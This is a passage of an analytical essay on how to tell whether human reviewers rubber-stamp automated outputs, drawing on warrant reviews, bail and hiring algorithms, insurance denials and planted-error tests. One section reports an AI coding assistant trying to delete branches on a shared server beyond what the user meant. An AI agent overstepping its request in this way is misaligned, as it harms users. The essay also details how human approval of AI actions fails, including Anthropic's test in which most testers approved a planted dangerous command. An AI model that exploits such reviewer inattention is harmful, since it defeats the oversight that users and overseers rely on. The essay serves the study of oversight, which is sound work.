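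The Utah judiciary disputes the findings. It said in a statement, reported by KSL NewsRadio in *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants* (2026), that the researchers had declined to correct inaccuracies in the data and that judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant. The parts of the statement that KSL quoted do not specify the inaccuracies. But an average of 12 minutes is compatible with a median of three, because the median shows how long an ordinary review lasts, and a few interrupted reviews can raise the mean far above that. In the researchers' own data, the mean was almost 23 minutes and fell to nine when they removed the 17 longest reviews, one of which ran for 126 days, presumably because somebody left a file open.

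### Time that rises with the case

Even a median doesn't show how a reviewer handles different cases. Suppose two caseworkers in the benefits office both average three minutes per claim. One spends three minutes on every claim. The other spends one minute on each of the 80% of claims that are routine and 11 minutes on each of the rest. The second caseworker is responding to something in the files. The first may be reading carefully or may just be working at a habitual pace.

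De Figueiredo and colleagues reported almost no such response in Utah. The correlation between the length of an affidavit and the time a judge spent on it was 0.069, or 0.066 when they counted only the factual passages, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. They took this as a sign that length did not affect review time.

However, a few extreme values can dominate this kind of correlation, and the data still included approvals that took up to 43 hours. The medians for different types of crime suggest that length did matter. The table covers approved warrants that each concerned a single type of crime, and its last column shows the median length divided by the median time.

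| Type of crime | Median length (words) | Median review time | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle | 659 | 1:58 | 335 |
| Drugs (only 31 warrants) | 852 | 2:08 | 399 |
| Property | 1,149 | 3:22 | 341 |
| Violence | 1,190 | 3:17 | 362 |
| Other | 1,403 | 3:25 | 411 |
| Vice and morals | 1,416 | 3:49 | 371 |

The longest type of affidavit was about twice as long as the shortest, and judges spent about twice as long on it. Length was also a statistically significant predictor of review time in regressions that controlled for other factors. Judges therefore seem to have read or skimmed at a fairly steady pace rather than approved affidavits without looking. The comparison is rough, since judges may have slowed down because the crime was serious, not because the affidavit was long.

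Length is only a stand-in for difficulty. In the benefits office, a better measure would be whether the documents conflict with the software's proposal. If a caseworker spends no longer on claims where a doctor's letter contradicts the proposal than on claims where the two agree, she is probably missing the contradiction. If she does slow down, she has probably noticed something, but she may still decide that the software knows better. Even a strong link between time and difficulty therefore does not show that she would have rejected a wrong proposal.

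### Which files the reviewer opened

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the United Kingdom, examined how employers use software that scores job applicants. Most of the employers said the scores only supported their hiring managers' decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that the regulator frequently saw evidence suggesting that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. This finding describes what managers probably did and is not a count of unopened applications.

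The ICO illustrates the problem with the example of a manager whose software marks candidates green, amber or red. She was trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that she rubber-stamped the rejections of the red candidates, even though she properly reviewed others in the same process.

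An overall agreement rate would not show which decisions the manager had actually reviewed. For example, the software might recommend 100 applicants for interview and 900 for rejection. The manager reads the 100 recommended applications closely and turns down 60 of them, then confirms all 900 rejections unread. Her agreement rate is 94%, and her 60 overrides make her look like an active reviewer, but she could not have found any good candidate whom the software had scored too low.

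An access log records which documents a reviewer opened, when, and whether this was before or after the decision. In the ICO's example, a log broken down by score would show that the manager opened every recommended application and none of the others. The employer could see this without knowing which rejected candidates deserved an interview. Its written policy would not reveal the pattern, because the manager had been told to read everything.

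An unopened file is strong evidence that a reviewer knew nothing about the case only if the reviewer had no other way to learn what the file contained. A VioGén officer who has just interviewed a woman and typed up her answers does not need to open the form again, and a caseworker may have discussed a claim by telephone. The log has to record these other sources of information before anyone can conclude that the reviewer knew nothing.

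Knowing that a reviewer opened the file proves even less, because the reviewer may not have read it. The file may also lack the evidence that would expose the error, as may have happened when Spanish police assessed Lobna Hemid. If it contains only the data that the software used, a reviewer can find mistakes in how the software handled the data but not facts missing from the data.

A reviewer can also consult the right records and draw the wrong conclusion. Cigna used PxDx to refuse a claim from Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, for a $350 blood test that confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no previous deficiency, ProPublica reported. Van Terheyden could hardly have documented a deficiency without a test. An outside doctor later found that the test had been necessary.

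### The cost of disagreeing

A reviewer may have formal authority to disagree but no power to change the decision. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that does not work. An organisation can test for these by entering a rejection and checking whether it takes effect. VioGén would fail this test for any score that is too high, because reviewers can only raise scores.

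More often, the reviewer can disagree but must do more work to do so. A Utah judge who approves a warrant submits a document that the system has mostly filled in, while a judge who denies one must give a reason. The median denial took 6 minutes 54 seconds, more than twice as long as the median approval. De Figueiredo and colleagues point out that in theory a denial should be quicker, since a judge can deny an application over one missing element but needs all of them to approve it. The timestamps do not show how much of the extra time went into writing the reason and how much into the closer reading that led to the denial.

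The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) system has prompted a dispute about this kind of imbalance. IPIC applies rules to immigration records and recommends which action officials should consider next. In a statement quoted in an ICO decision notice, the Home Office said that a member of staff accepts or rejects every recommendation, that there are no targets for either, and that IPIC "is not an automated decision-making tool".

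The campaign group Privacy International disagrees. In August 2025 it asked the ICO to act against IPIC and a second tool, as it explains in *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, it objects partly because officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. Privacy International adds that officials have less time to correct a mistaken acceptance than a mistaken rejection. It also argues that heavy caseloads and targets push staff towards accepting recommendations, which is easier. The Home Office's assurance does not fully address this, because an official with no target for acceptances may still have a target for the number of cases completed.

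These features give officials a reason to accept doubtful recommendations, but they do not show how often officials do so. A statement on behalf of affected migrants, published by Privacy International, says that officials sometimes accepted recommendations without recording reasons. If the system does not prompt officials for reasons, we would expect both careful and careless officials to leave them out.

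Signal detection theory gives an idea of how much damage unequal effort could do. The reviewer from the earlier example catches 80% of errors and overturns 5% of correct outputs. If she had to write a report for each rejection, and this raised her threshold for objecting by half a standard deviation, her catch rate would fall to 63% and her false override rate to 1.6%. If 1% of outputs are wrong, her agreement rate would rise from 94.3% to 97.8%, although she would be as good at telling wrong outputs from correct ones as before.

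The organisation may have good reasons to ask for the report. Requiring one discourages careless overrides, which in this example fall by two thirds, and the report can help developers find faults in the software. Sterz and colleagues note that having to justify a decision may also make people more attentive. They worry, however, about a reviewer who knows that an output is wrong but lets it pass because she doubts she can explain why.

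Another way to remove the imbalance is to make approval harder. The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) reported that some groups wanted Utah to require judges to explain in writing why they had approved a warrant. An explanation that referred to particular facts in the affidavit would be some evidence that the judge had read them, but a sentence the judge could paste into every approval would only add work.

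### Would four conditions be enough?

Sterz and colleagues, who come from computer science, law, philosophy and psychology, try to list everything a person needs to oversee an automated system effectively. They start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risks and arrive at four conditions.

| Condition | Meaning | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | Her rejections have no effect |
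| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the situation, including the risk and how to reduce it | She never sees the evidence that an output is wrong |
| Self-control | She can decide on any available course of action and carry it out | The work is so dull that her mind wanders |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to do what the role requires | She wants only to clear the queue |

They propose that oversight is effective if and only if the person meets all four conditions. In their view, meeting the first three makes her morally responsible for what happens, so they summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They treat each condition as a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

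Whether the four conditions rule out rubber-stamping depends on how strictly one defines epistemic access. On a strict definition, it means that the reviewer recognises when an output is wrong and knows what to do about it. If she also has the power to correct the output, the self-control to act and the wish to do so, she will correct it, which rules out rubber-stamping. But confirming that she has epistemic access in this sense requires finding out how she responds to wrong outputs, and that is the counterfactual evidence that procedural criteria were supposed to replace.

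An auditor is more likely to check a weaker version, namely whether the reviewer has the file, the training and an explanation of the output. A caseworker who has all of these, and who is alert, conscientious and free to object, may still defer to software that has been right for months and stop looking for contradictions. Sterz and colleagues list automation bias among the things that undermine epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, and they note that it is especially likely when a system performs well. On their account, this caseworker would not really meet the conditions, but a checklist of files and training would not reveal that.

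A reviewer can avoid rubber-stamping and still not provide effective oversight, which also requires fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and deliberately overrides it when it ranks people of colour highly. He is not rubber-stamping, because his decisions depend closely on the system's output, but he makes the results worse.

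### Why conditions are still worth checking

The best argument for procedural criteria is that they require no ground truth. Even when nobody can tell whether a high VioGén score was right, an auditor can find out whether the officer had the woman's statement and was free to change the risk level. Procedural checks also need less data. Estimating a catch rate takes thousands of claims, but an auditor can see from one afternoon's log that a caseworker confirmed 400 claims without opening any of them.

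An office can identify some failures of human review before a system makes its first decision. If software will produce 10,000 proposals a month and ten caseworkers can each spend 140 hours reviewing them, they will have 8.4 minutes per proposal. If a proper reading takes 15 minutes, they can properly read at most 56% of the proposals. The office can then hire more people or send fewer cases for review before any claimant receives a wrong decision.

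Early detection matters because many errors would otherwise never come to light. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal. Van Terheyden appealed, and the correction took seven months. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx claims each had handled, so its managers could have seen from one month's figures that nobody was reading the files.

Critics of human oversight object that requiring a reviewer can lend legitimacy to a flawed system. Sterz and colleagues cite researchers who call for evidence that people can provide effective oversight before anyone relies on them for it. Procedural criteria do not provide that evidence, and organisations can meet some of them without improving the review. If the benefits office disabled the "approve" button for the first two minutes, the recorded review time for every claim would be at least two minutes,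 even if the caseworker never looked at the screen.

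## What changed decisions and reversals can show

A reviewer can have good working conditions without the review making any difference, so critics often ask how many decisions it changed. Their case is strongest when it changed none. If a caseworker confirms all 10,000 of the software's proposals, every claimant gets the result they would have got without her, however carefully she read the files. Meanwhile, the office pays her salary and claimants wait longer.

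The office could reply that she is there to catch a rare and very damaging error that has not come up yet. It could also say that her presence led other people to remove errors before the proposals reached her, in which case her log would not show her effect.

### Changes made before the final version

The United States Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court hears government requests to spy on suspected foreign agents, usually in secret. In 2013, press reports repeatedly mentioned that it approved over 99% of them. Its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, explained in letters to the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate Judiciary Committee that this percentage covers only final applications, and that much of the court's work happens earlier (Walton, 2013).

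The government normally sends the court a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. A lawyer on the court's staff checks it, often telephones the government to ask questions, and writes an analysis for the judge on duty. The judge forms a preliminary view, which the staff pass on to the government. The government can then add information, narrow its request, ask for a hearing, go ahead unchanged or give up. If it gives up before filing a final application, the statistics show no refusal.

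The court had just begun to count these interventions. In 24.4% of the matters submitted from July to September 2013, its questions or actions led to substantive changes in the information the government provided or the powers the court granted. The count excluded corrected typing errors. The court could therefore seem to approve nearly everything or to change about a quarter of what it received, depending on whether one looks at the final or the original applications.

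The 24.4% figure also has weaknesses. Walton acknowledged that most of the exchanges were informal, and that it could be "a judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it. The technology magazine CIO reported that Stephen Vladeck, a law professor, called the data "practically useless" without a deeper sense of what the court was pushing back on. A judge who demands better evidence against a suspect has done more than one who shortens an order by a week, but each adds one to the count. KBIA (2013), a public radio station in Missouri, pointed out that critics could also use the letter to accuse the court of working too closely with government lawyers, since the court's staff sometimes met them two or three times a week.

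Walton also compared his court with the ordinary federal and state courts that approve wiretaps in criminal cases. From 2008 to 2012, those courts turned down five of 13,593 applications. The comparison shows that his court's approval rate was not unusual, but it doesn't show how closely either his court or the others reviewed the applications they approved.

The general mechanism is that people correct or hold back weak cases when they expect a check. Drafts and telephone notes can show some of this, but not the requests that an official never wrote because he knew the judge would refuse them.

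The people who build the software can anticipate what reviewers will reverse. Suppose the benefits office's software counts repaid loans as income, and caseworkers reverse 300 refusals in a year for this reason. The developers then correct the rule. The next year, caseworkers have no such refusals to reverse, and their agreement rate rises because their earlier reviews led to the correction.

Political scientists faced a similar problem when they debated whether the US Congress controls federal agencies. Congress rarely overrules or punishes an agency. Barry Weingast and Mark Moran argued in 1983 that Congress could still have firm control, since officials who know what it will tolerate have reason to stay within those limits. Terry Moe objected that perfect control and no control can then look alike, because Congress does nothing in either case. This problem is called observational equivalence,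 which means that two explanations predict the same observations, so collecting more of those observations does not show which explanation is right.

A better test is to look for something that the explanations predict differently. Weingast and Moran studied whether the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, pursued different cases when the membership of the congressional subcommittees overseeing it changed. One could run a similar test on the surveillance court, whose judges took turns on duty for a week at a time. If the government withheld more requests in a strict judge's week, that would be evidence of anticipation. An organisation still needs evidence of this kind if it attributes its high agreement rate to its reviewers' deterrent effect.

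### Judges who overrule an algorithm

A reviewer who changes many decisions may make the results worse, even though she looks independent. In a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, software estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. It recommends release or detention, and a judge decides. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) analyses 37,855 of these cases, which 62 judges handled between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges rejected 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. Overall, they agreed with the software in 82% of cases, a rate few people would call rubber-stamping.

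A judge who releases very few defendants will see little misconduct, even if she chooses them badly. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 83% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if she had instead released the 83% with the lowest risk scores.

On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15% relative to the mean. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

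Skilled and unskilled judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants with similar scores and records, so the override rate would not have identified the skilled judges. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. Unskilled judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

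A judge whose overrides are no better than random is still rubber-stamping in the strict sense, even if she thought hard about every case.

These results assume that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct, as the law there requires. A judge who cares mostly about violent crime might look unskilled because she tolerates missed court dates. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis for different kinds of misconduct and found similar results.

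### Outcomes nobody can observe

The court's records show which released defendants got into trouble, but they cannot show what detained defendants would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the judge's own decision determines which cases have a label, meaning a known outcome.

| Algorithm recommends | Judge decides | Does anyone learn whether the defendant would have misbehaved? |
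|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | Yes |
| Release | Detain (override) | No |
| Detain | Release (override) | Yes |
| Detain | Detain | No |

Suppose the algorithm recommends releasing 1,000 people. The judge releases 880, of whom 132 later miss court or commit a new offence, and detains the other 120. Nobody knows how many of those 120 would have done the same, so the total could have been anywhere from 132 to 252 if she had followed every recommendation. The people she jailed may all have gone on to miss court or offend, or none of them may have.

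This uncertainty can be large enough to make a study inconclusive. When Angelova and colleagues filled in the missing outcomes using the best assumption and then the worst, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

They narrowed it down using the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges almost at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, and their records show roughly what happens when nearly all such people go free. For a given score cut-off, the researchers compared the judges' release rates with the misconduct rates among those they released, then extended the pattern to a hypothetical judge who releases everybody below the cut-off. Repeating this for many cut-offs gave them an estimate for the algorithm at each judge's release rate.

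The estimate depends on the method used to extend the pattern, though other methods gave similar results. It also depends on random assignment, so a benefits office that gives its hardest claims to its best caseworkers cannot make the same comparison.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Employers face selective labels too, because they learn how long their hires stay but not how rejected applicants would have done. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, dealt with this by comparing managers. They studied 15 firms that hired for work similar to data entry or answering calls. A test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from most to least promising, and managers could use or ignore the rating. The data after the test's introduction cover about 91,000 hires and 445 managers.

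An "exception" meant hiring a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. Hoffman and colleagues found that managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even among managers with similar applicants to choose from. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more of them should have ended up with better workers.

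Early departures were expensive for these firms. New recruits spent their first weeks in paid training, and half of the workers whose departure the researchers observed had left within 99 days. At the firms that recorded hourly output, the researchers found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in return for faster workers. The test seems to have been useful, since NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* reports that relying on it lengthened the average stay by about 15%.

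The main weakness is that the data do not include job offers. If a manager hired a yellow applicant after green applicants turned down offers, the hire looks like an exception even though the manager followed the test. An unpleasant workplace could have more offers refused and also lose its workers sooner, which would make exceptions look harmful when they were not. Hoffman and colleagues ran further analyses to limit such problems.

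In these firms, frequent exceptions were a bad sign. Among the bail judges, override frequency did not indicate whether their judgement was good or bad. Neither study supports treating a higher override rate as evidence of better review.

### When the output is already good

Adjustments can also fail because people change the wrong outputs. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe an experiment that tested this in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs. In 2021 they asked 292 students at ETH Zurich to predict from short personal profiles how other people had done in a mathematics test. The students could get an estimate from a statistical model or from other people, and some could adjust it before submitting their prediction.

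The students' adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than estimates with small ones, and when they adjusted an estimate with a large error, they tended to change it by less. The students had no special expertise in the task and little information beyond the profile, so professionals with a full file might do better. But an auditor who counted only adjustments would have concluded that the students were actively reviewing the estimates.

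Whether a reviewer's changes help also depends on how good the output was. If every wrong decision does equal harm, review reduces the total only when the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces:

e·c > (1 − e)·f

If a caseworker catches 60% of wrong proposals and overturns 3% of correct ones, then in 10,000 proposals of which 20% are wrong, she corrects 1,200 errors and introduces 240. If a software update then cuts the error rate to 2%, she corrects 120 errors and introduces 294 in the same number of proposals. Her skill has not changed, but her review now adds a net 174 wrong decisions, whereas before it prevented a net 960. She now overrides about 4% of proposals, which might look like a healthy amount of disagreement.

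*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) found a similar pattern in a trial at Yale, in which over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers worked either alone or with one of 13 AI models. Experienced professionals graded the results out of 7. On tasks that involved analysis and writing but no outside tools, people working alone averaged 3.52 and those with AI averaged 4.34.

Merali also had the models do these tasks alone. The weakest models scored about 3.3 to 3.7 and the best averaged more than 6, while people using a model scored around 4.35 regardless of which model they had. People using a model therefore scored higher than the weakest models did alone, but lower than the best ones. Merali concludes that participants made the best models' work worse.

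That conclusion goes further than the design allows. Participants used a chatbot rather than editing the finished answer that graders had scored, so some of the loss may have come from vague questions or from not asking for a complete answer. The trial shows that adding a person to a strong system can lower quality, but it does not isolate the effect of a reviewer's changes.

### Drug alerts and expert judgement

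Hospitals can check more directly whether overrides were right. When a doctor prescribes a drug, software may warn of an allergy, an interaction or an unsuitable dose. If the doctor overrides the warning, experts can later check the patient's record to see whether that was appropriate.

Doctors override many alerts from clinical decision software. ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI*, a guide for organisations, puts the share at over 90%, citing a 2012 review. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014), Nanji and colleagues found a lower rate of just over half. They judged about half of those overrides appropriate, but the proportion depended heavily on the type of alert.

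Doctors overrode about 78% of alerts about kidney function and 77% of those about allergies. The researchers judged 12% of the kidney overrides appropriate and 92% of the allergy overrides. If these proportions hold, for every 100 alerts of each type, doctors wrongly dismissed about 69 kidney warnings and six allergy warnings, a difference that the override rates alone would not reveal.

Even a high share of appropriate overrides does not prove that doctors read the alerts. If 92% of allergy alerts are false alarms, a doctor who dismisses every one unread will be right 92% of the time. Like a reviewer who approves every decision automatically, she would respond the same way whether or not the alert was sound. Researchers would need to know whether she heeds the 8% that are valid.

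Experts also have to examine the alerts that doctors accepted, because a doctor may obey a false alarm and withhold a drug that the patient needed. They should judge both kinds of decision by what the doctor could have known at the time.

### Reversals on appeal

Appeals look like they already provide this expert check, because somebody examines the decision again. They are central to a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest health insurer in the United States, over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how much care, such as nursing home care, a patient will need after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs are patients or representatives of patients who have since died. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the government's health insurance for older people.

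The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth denies care using a model, nH Predict, that has a 90% error rate, knowing that only about 0.2% of policyholders will appeal. A UnitedHealth spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company does not use nH Predict to decide coverage, and a company statement quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* said that medical directors make those decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the allegations about error rates and appeals. It adds that the court has dismissed most of the claims and has not certified the case as a class action.

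Both of the plaintiffs' numbers are weaker than they look. The 0.2% comes from a study by KFF, a health policy research organisation, that covered Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, not Medicare Advantage. The plaintiffs also allege that the insurer or a federal administrative law judge reverses over 90% of denials, but they do so only "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they cannot yet prove. UnitedHealth replies that this statement seems to refer to the whole Medicare Advantage market.

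KFF also analysed federal data on Medicare Advantage. In 2023 patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the insurers' refusals to approve treatment in advance, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals appealed, or about 9.6% of all refusals. Nobody appealed the other 88.3%, so the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 9.6% to 97.9%, even if every reversal corrected an error and every refusal upheld on appeal was right.

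This is another form of selective labels, in which the patient decides which cases are reviewed again. People probably appeal more often when they have a strong case, a helpful doctor or a large bill. If so, the reversal rate overstates the share of refusals that were wrong. The next table shows how large this effect could be, assuming that the complaint's 90% figure is accurate and that appeals always reach the right answer.

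| Share of all refusals that are wrong | How many times as likely a wrongly refused patient is to appeal |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 20% | 36 |
| 5% | 171 |

A 90% reversal rate means a 90% error rate only if patients are equally likely to appeal right and wrong refusals. If they appeal wrong refusals more often, the error rate is lower than 90%. But the complaint argues that many of these patients are too ill or too poor to appeal, and if those with the strongest cases are the least able to pursue them, the error rate could be higher than 90%.

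A reversal does not always mean that the first decision was wrong. The patient may have sent new records or become sicker, or the insurer may have given in because a dispute would cost more than the treatment. An unsuccessful appeal also does not prove that the refusal was right, because a claim can fail on the first appeal and succeed later, as happened with a vitamin D test that Cigna refused.

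The complaint cites the reversal rates as evidence that the model is inaccurate and that human review is lacking. The claim about human review is harder to defend, because a doctor who reads every file will still lose many appeals if the rule they apply is too strict, and one who signs everything unread will lose few if the software is accurate and its rules are sound. The appeals record also omits the refusals that a reviewer prevented, so it cannot be used to calculate the share of errors that reviewers catch.

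Patients have no reason to appeal when an insurer approves care they did not need. Appeals therefore test only decisions that went against the patient. To learn about the rest, an insurer would have to re-examine a random sample of refusals and approvals, including those nobody challenged.

### Targets for overrides

Organisations may be tempted to set a minimum override rate because a low rate looks suspicious. ThinkTech suggests that a rate consistently below 5% may indicate rubber-stamping in cases where some disagreement is expected. It acknowledges that the system may instead be very accurate, and recommends comparing the rate with a baseline from the first period of use, when reviewers were more alert.

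The right override rate depends on how many proposals are wrong. If 1% of the benefits office's proposals are wrong, a perfect caseworker will override 1%, well below the 5% threshold. To reach the threshold, she would have to overturn 400 correct proposals in every 10,000, on top of the 100 wrong ones. If 20% of the proposals are wrong, as in the earlier example, she can reach 5% and still miss most of the errors.

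With a baseline, an office doesn't have to choose one number for every system, but the comparison requires assuming that the software's errors have stayed the same. A fall in the override rate from 6% to 2% could mean that caseworkers have grown complacent or that developers have fixed the faults caseworkers reported. The comparison is more useful when the office already knows that something has changed. If it knows that an update doubled the number of errors but the override rate stays the same, it has good reason to investigate.

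Making the threshold a quota would also let reviewers meet it with pointless changes. A caseworker who is short of overrides at the end of the month can alter a payment by a few pence or reverse a borderline decision she would otherwise have confirmed. The surveillance court was right to leave typing corrections out of its count, but no definition of a "substantive" change will exclude every change made only to be counted. Careful reviewers may also have to take time away from difficult files to find something to alter.

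An employer can also set a target that discourages changes. The UnitedHealth complaint alleges that staff had to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the length that nH Predict projected, and that the company disciplined or dismissed those who deviated. UnitedHealth Group denies this. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, so an employee under such a target could hardly ever act on a different opinion. The agreement rate would be close to 100% however accurate the projections were.

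## Testing reviewers with planted errors

Planting errors lets an organisation know which outputs are wrong, whereas it can only guess from override counts and appeals. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a test of this kind, in which more than a thousand participants supervised its programming assistant, Claude Code.

In manual mode, the coding assistant Claude Code asks developers for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these prompts, and a later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reported 97%. Anthropic does not explain the rise, which could mean that users had become less careful or that the assistant had become better.

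Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but it concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The rate also covers only the prompts that users still see. Anthropic says 62% of users had at some point either switched off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer.

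Users are much more likely to object when Claude Code shows them a plan of what it intends to do. They reject 39% of plans, so they are willing to disagree with it, at least about the direction of the work. But a developer can reject a sound plan because she prefers another approach, so this rejection rate is weak evidence of whether she would notice a dangerous command.

### One dangerous command per session

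Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

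Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The sample was large, so the 95% confidence interval is narrow, from about 12% to 16%.

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Fatigue or habit would explain the fall, but so could differences between the testers, because each saw only one dangerous command and the two percentages therefore describe different people. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so they are more likely to be in the later group. Choosing the command's position at random for each tester would largely solve this problem, but the company does not report whether the vendor did so.

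It also does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Ordinary users refuse 3% of prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, they were between four and five times as likely to refuse a dangerous one, so as a group they were not purely rubber-stamping. After 50 prompts, however, they refused only 5% of dangerous commands, which is so close to 3% that many of those refusals may have had nothing to do with the danger.

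The test could overestimate or underestimate how well developers catch mistakes at work. A clearly dangerous command is easier to spot than most real mistakes, so testers would catch it more often than developers catch real ones. But the testers had no files of their own to lose, and a developer might read more carefully before letting a program change her own work.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in a low figure. It published the test to justify a new default under which developers see far fewer prompts. Before the results came out, Cat Wu of Anthropic told a conference audience that the risks in the new mode were "far lower than the average human reviewer". The blogger Simon Willison, who interviewed her there, later relayed the results but did not repeat the test. The 13.6% is one interested party's measurement until somebody outside the company repeats the test, which is simple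 enough for another firm to copy easily.

### How to run the test

Suppose the benefits office wants to know how well its caseworkers catch the software's mistakes. It can start with real mistakes found in past complaints and appeals. Appeals won't reveal wrongful grants, so the office needs another source for those, such as a random sample of old decisions that experts have re-examined.

Real errors can look ordinary. In one example that Anthropic adapted from a log it keeps of its assistant's mistakes, a user asks the assistant to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated parallel versions of the code. The assistant tries to delete branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only those on her own machine. The command is not alarming in itself, so a reviewer has to compare it with the request to see what is wrong. This makes it a harder test than an obviously dangerous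 command.

Someone who did not write the planted error should then confirm that the proposal is wrong and that the file contains the evidence to show it. Otherwise the office may blame a caseworker for missing something she had no way to see.

The office mixes the planted proposals with ordinary ones, in the usual order and format. A strange reference number or an address that doesn't exist would reveal which ones are planted. The office also needs proposals it knows to be correct, or an expert check of everything the caseworkers overturn, because a caseworker who rejects every proposal will catch every planted error.

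For each planted error, the office records whether the caseworker changed it, what she changed it to and why, since she might reverse a wrongful refusal only because she misread the applicant's age. It also records how many of the correct cases she overturned. The catch rate c and the false override rate f then come from the same people doing the same work.

Finally, a planted error that a reviewer misses must not take effect. The office could send approvals of planted proposals to a holding queue instead of the payment system. Using invented claimants or copies of closed files is safer still, because a fault in the queue then cannot stop a real family's income.

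### Disagreeing without changing anything

A test should also record separately whether a reviewer noticed the error and whether she did anything about it. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) studied an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the system's scores and explanations, rated how far they agreed with each, and could revise their scores.

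The researchers had altered some of the system's scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong but did not tell them about the planted errors. The researchers had to discard 8 of the 34 altered scores because the right answer was unclear or depended on knowledge from outside the video, which left 26.

The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and with 10% of the scores that were correct. They caught 29% of the scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. The catch rate for planted errors therefore depends heavily on how large the tester makes them.

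Dong and colleagues emphasise a more favourable result from the same ratings. For a randomly chosen pair of one planted and one correct score, the experts agreed less with the planted one 77% of the time. In more than half of cases, though, their doubts about the planted score were too weak to count as disagreement.

Disagreement was also only weakly related to revision. The experts revised their own scores 21% of the time after seeing a planted score and 17% of the time after seeing a correct one. Someone who looked only at the revisions would have concluded that the experts could barely tell planted scores from correct ones.

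Dong and colleagues correctly infer that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their ratings, but in this experiment that may not have been a failure. The experts had already given their own scores, so an expert who saw a wrong score from the system could respond correctly by leaving hers alone. About one in six of the revisions that followed a planted score moved towards the error. In the benefits office, by contrast, a wrong proposal takes effect unless the caseworker changes it, so a caseworker who notices a mistake and does nothing lets it through.

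The screening also excluded planted errors that viewers cannot recognise from the video alone, which made the planted errors easier to catch than some natural ones. One natural error of the excluded type was in a biology video that placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. In the unaided round, all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

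### Doctors and a failing system

The heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues is also a planted-error test, because the researchers edited the AI system's recommendations by hand. They told participants that the system had been right 96% of the time in validation, then made its advice worse over four blocks of ten recordings until all of it was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the system always gave the wrong one of two possible answers, so participants caught 58% of its errors. They would have caught about 50% by ignoring the system and guessing.

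Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the recommendation, and could then change their answer. Researchers call this "cognitive forcing" and hope it makes people rely on their own judgement. In the last block, the participants who judged first got 52% right, against 65% for those who saw the recommendation first, although Schlicker and colleagues had expected judging first to help.

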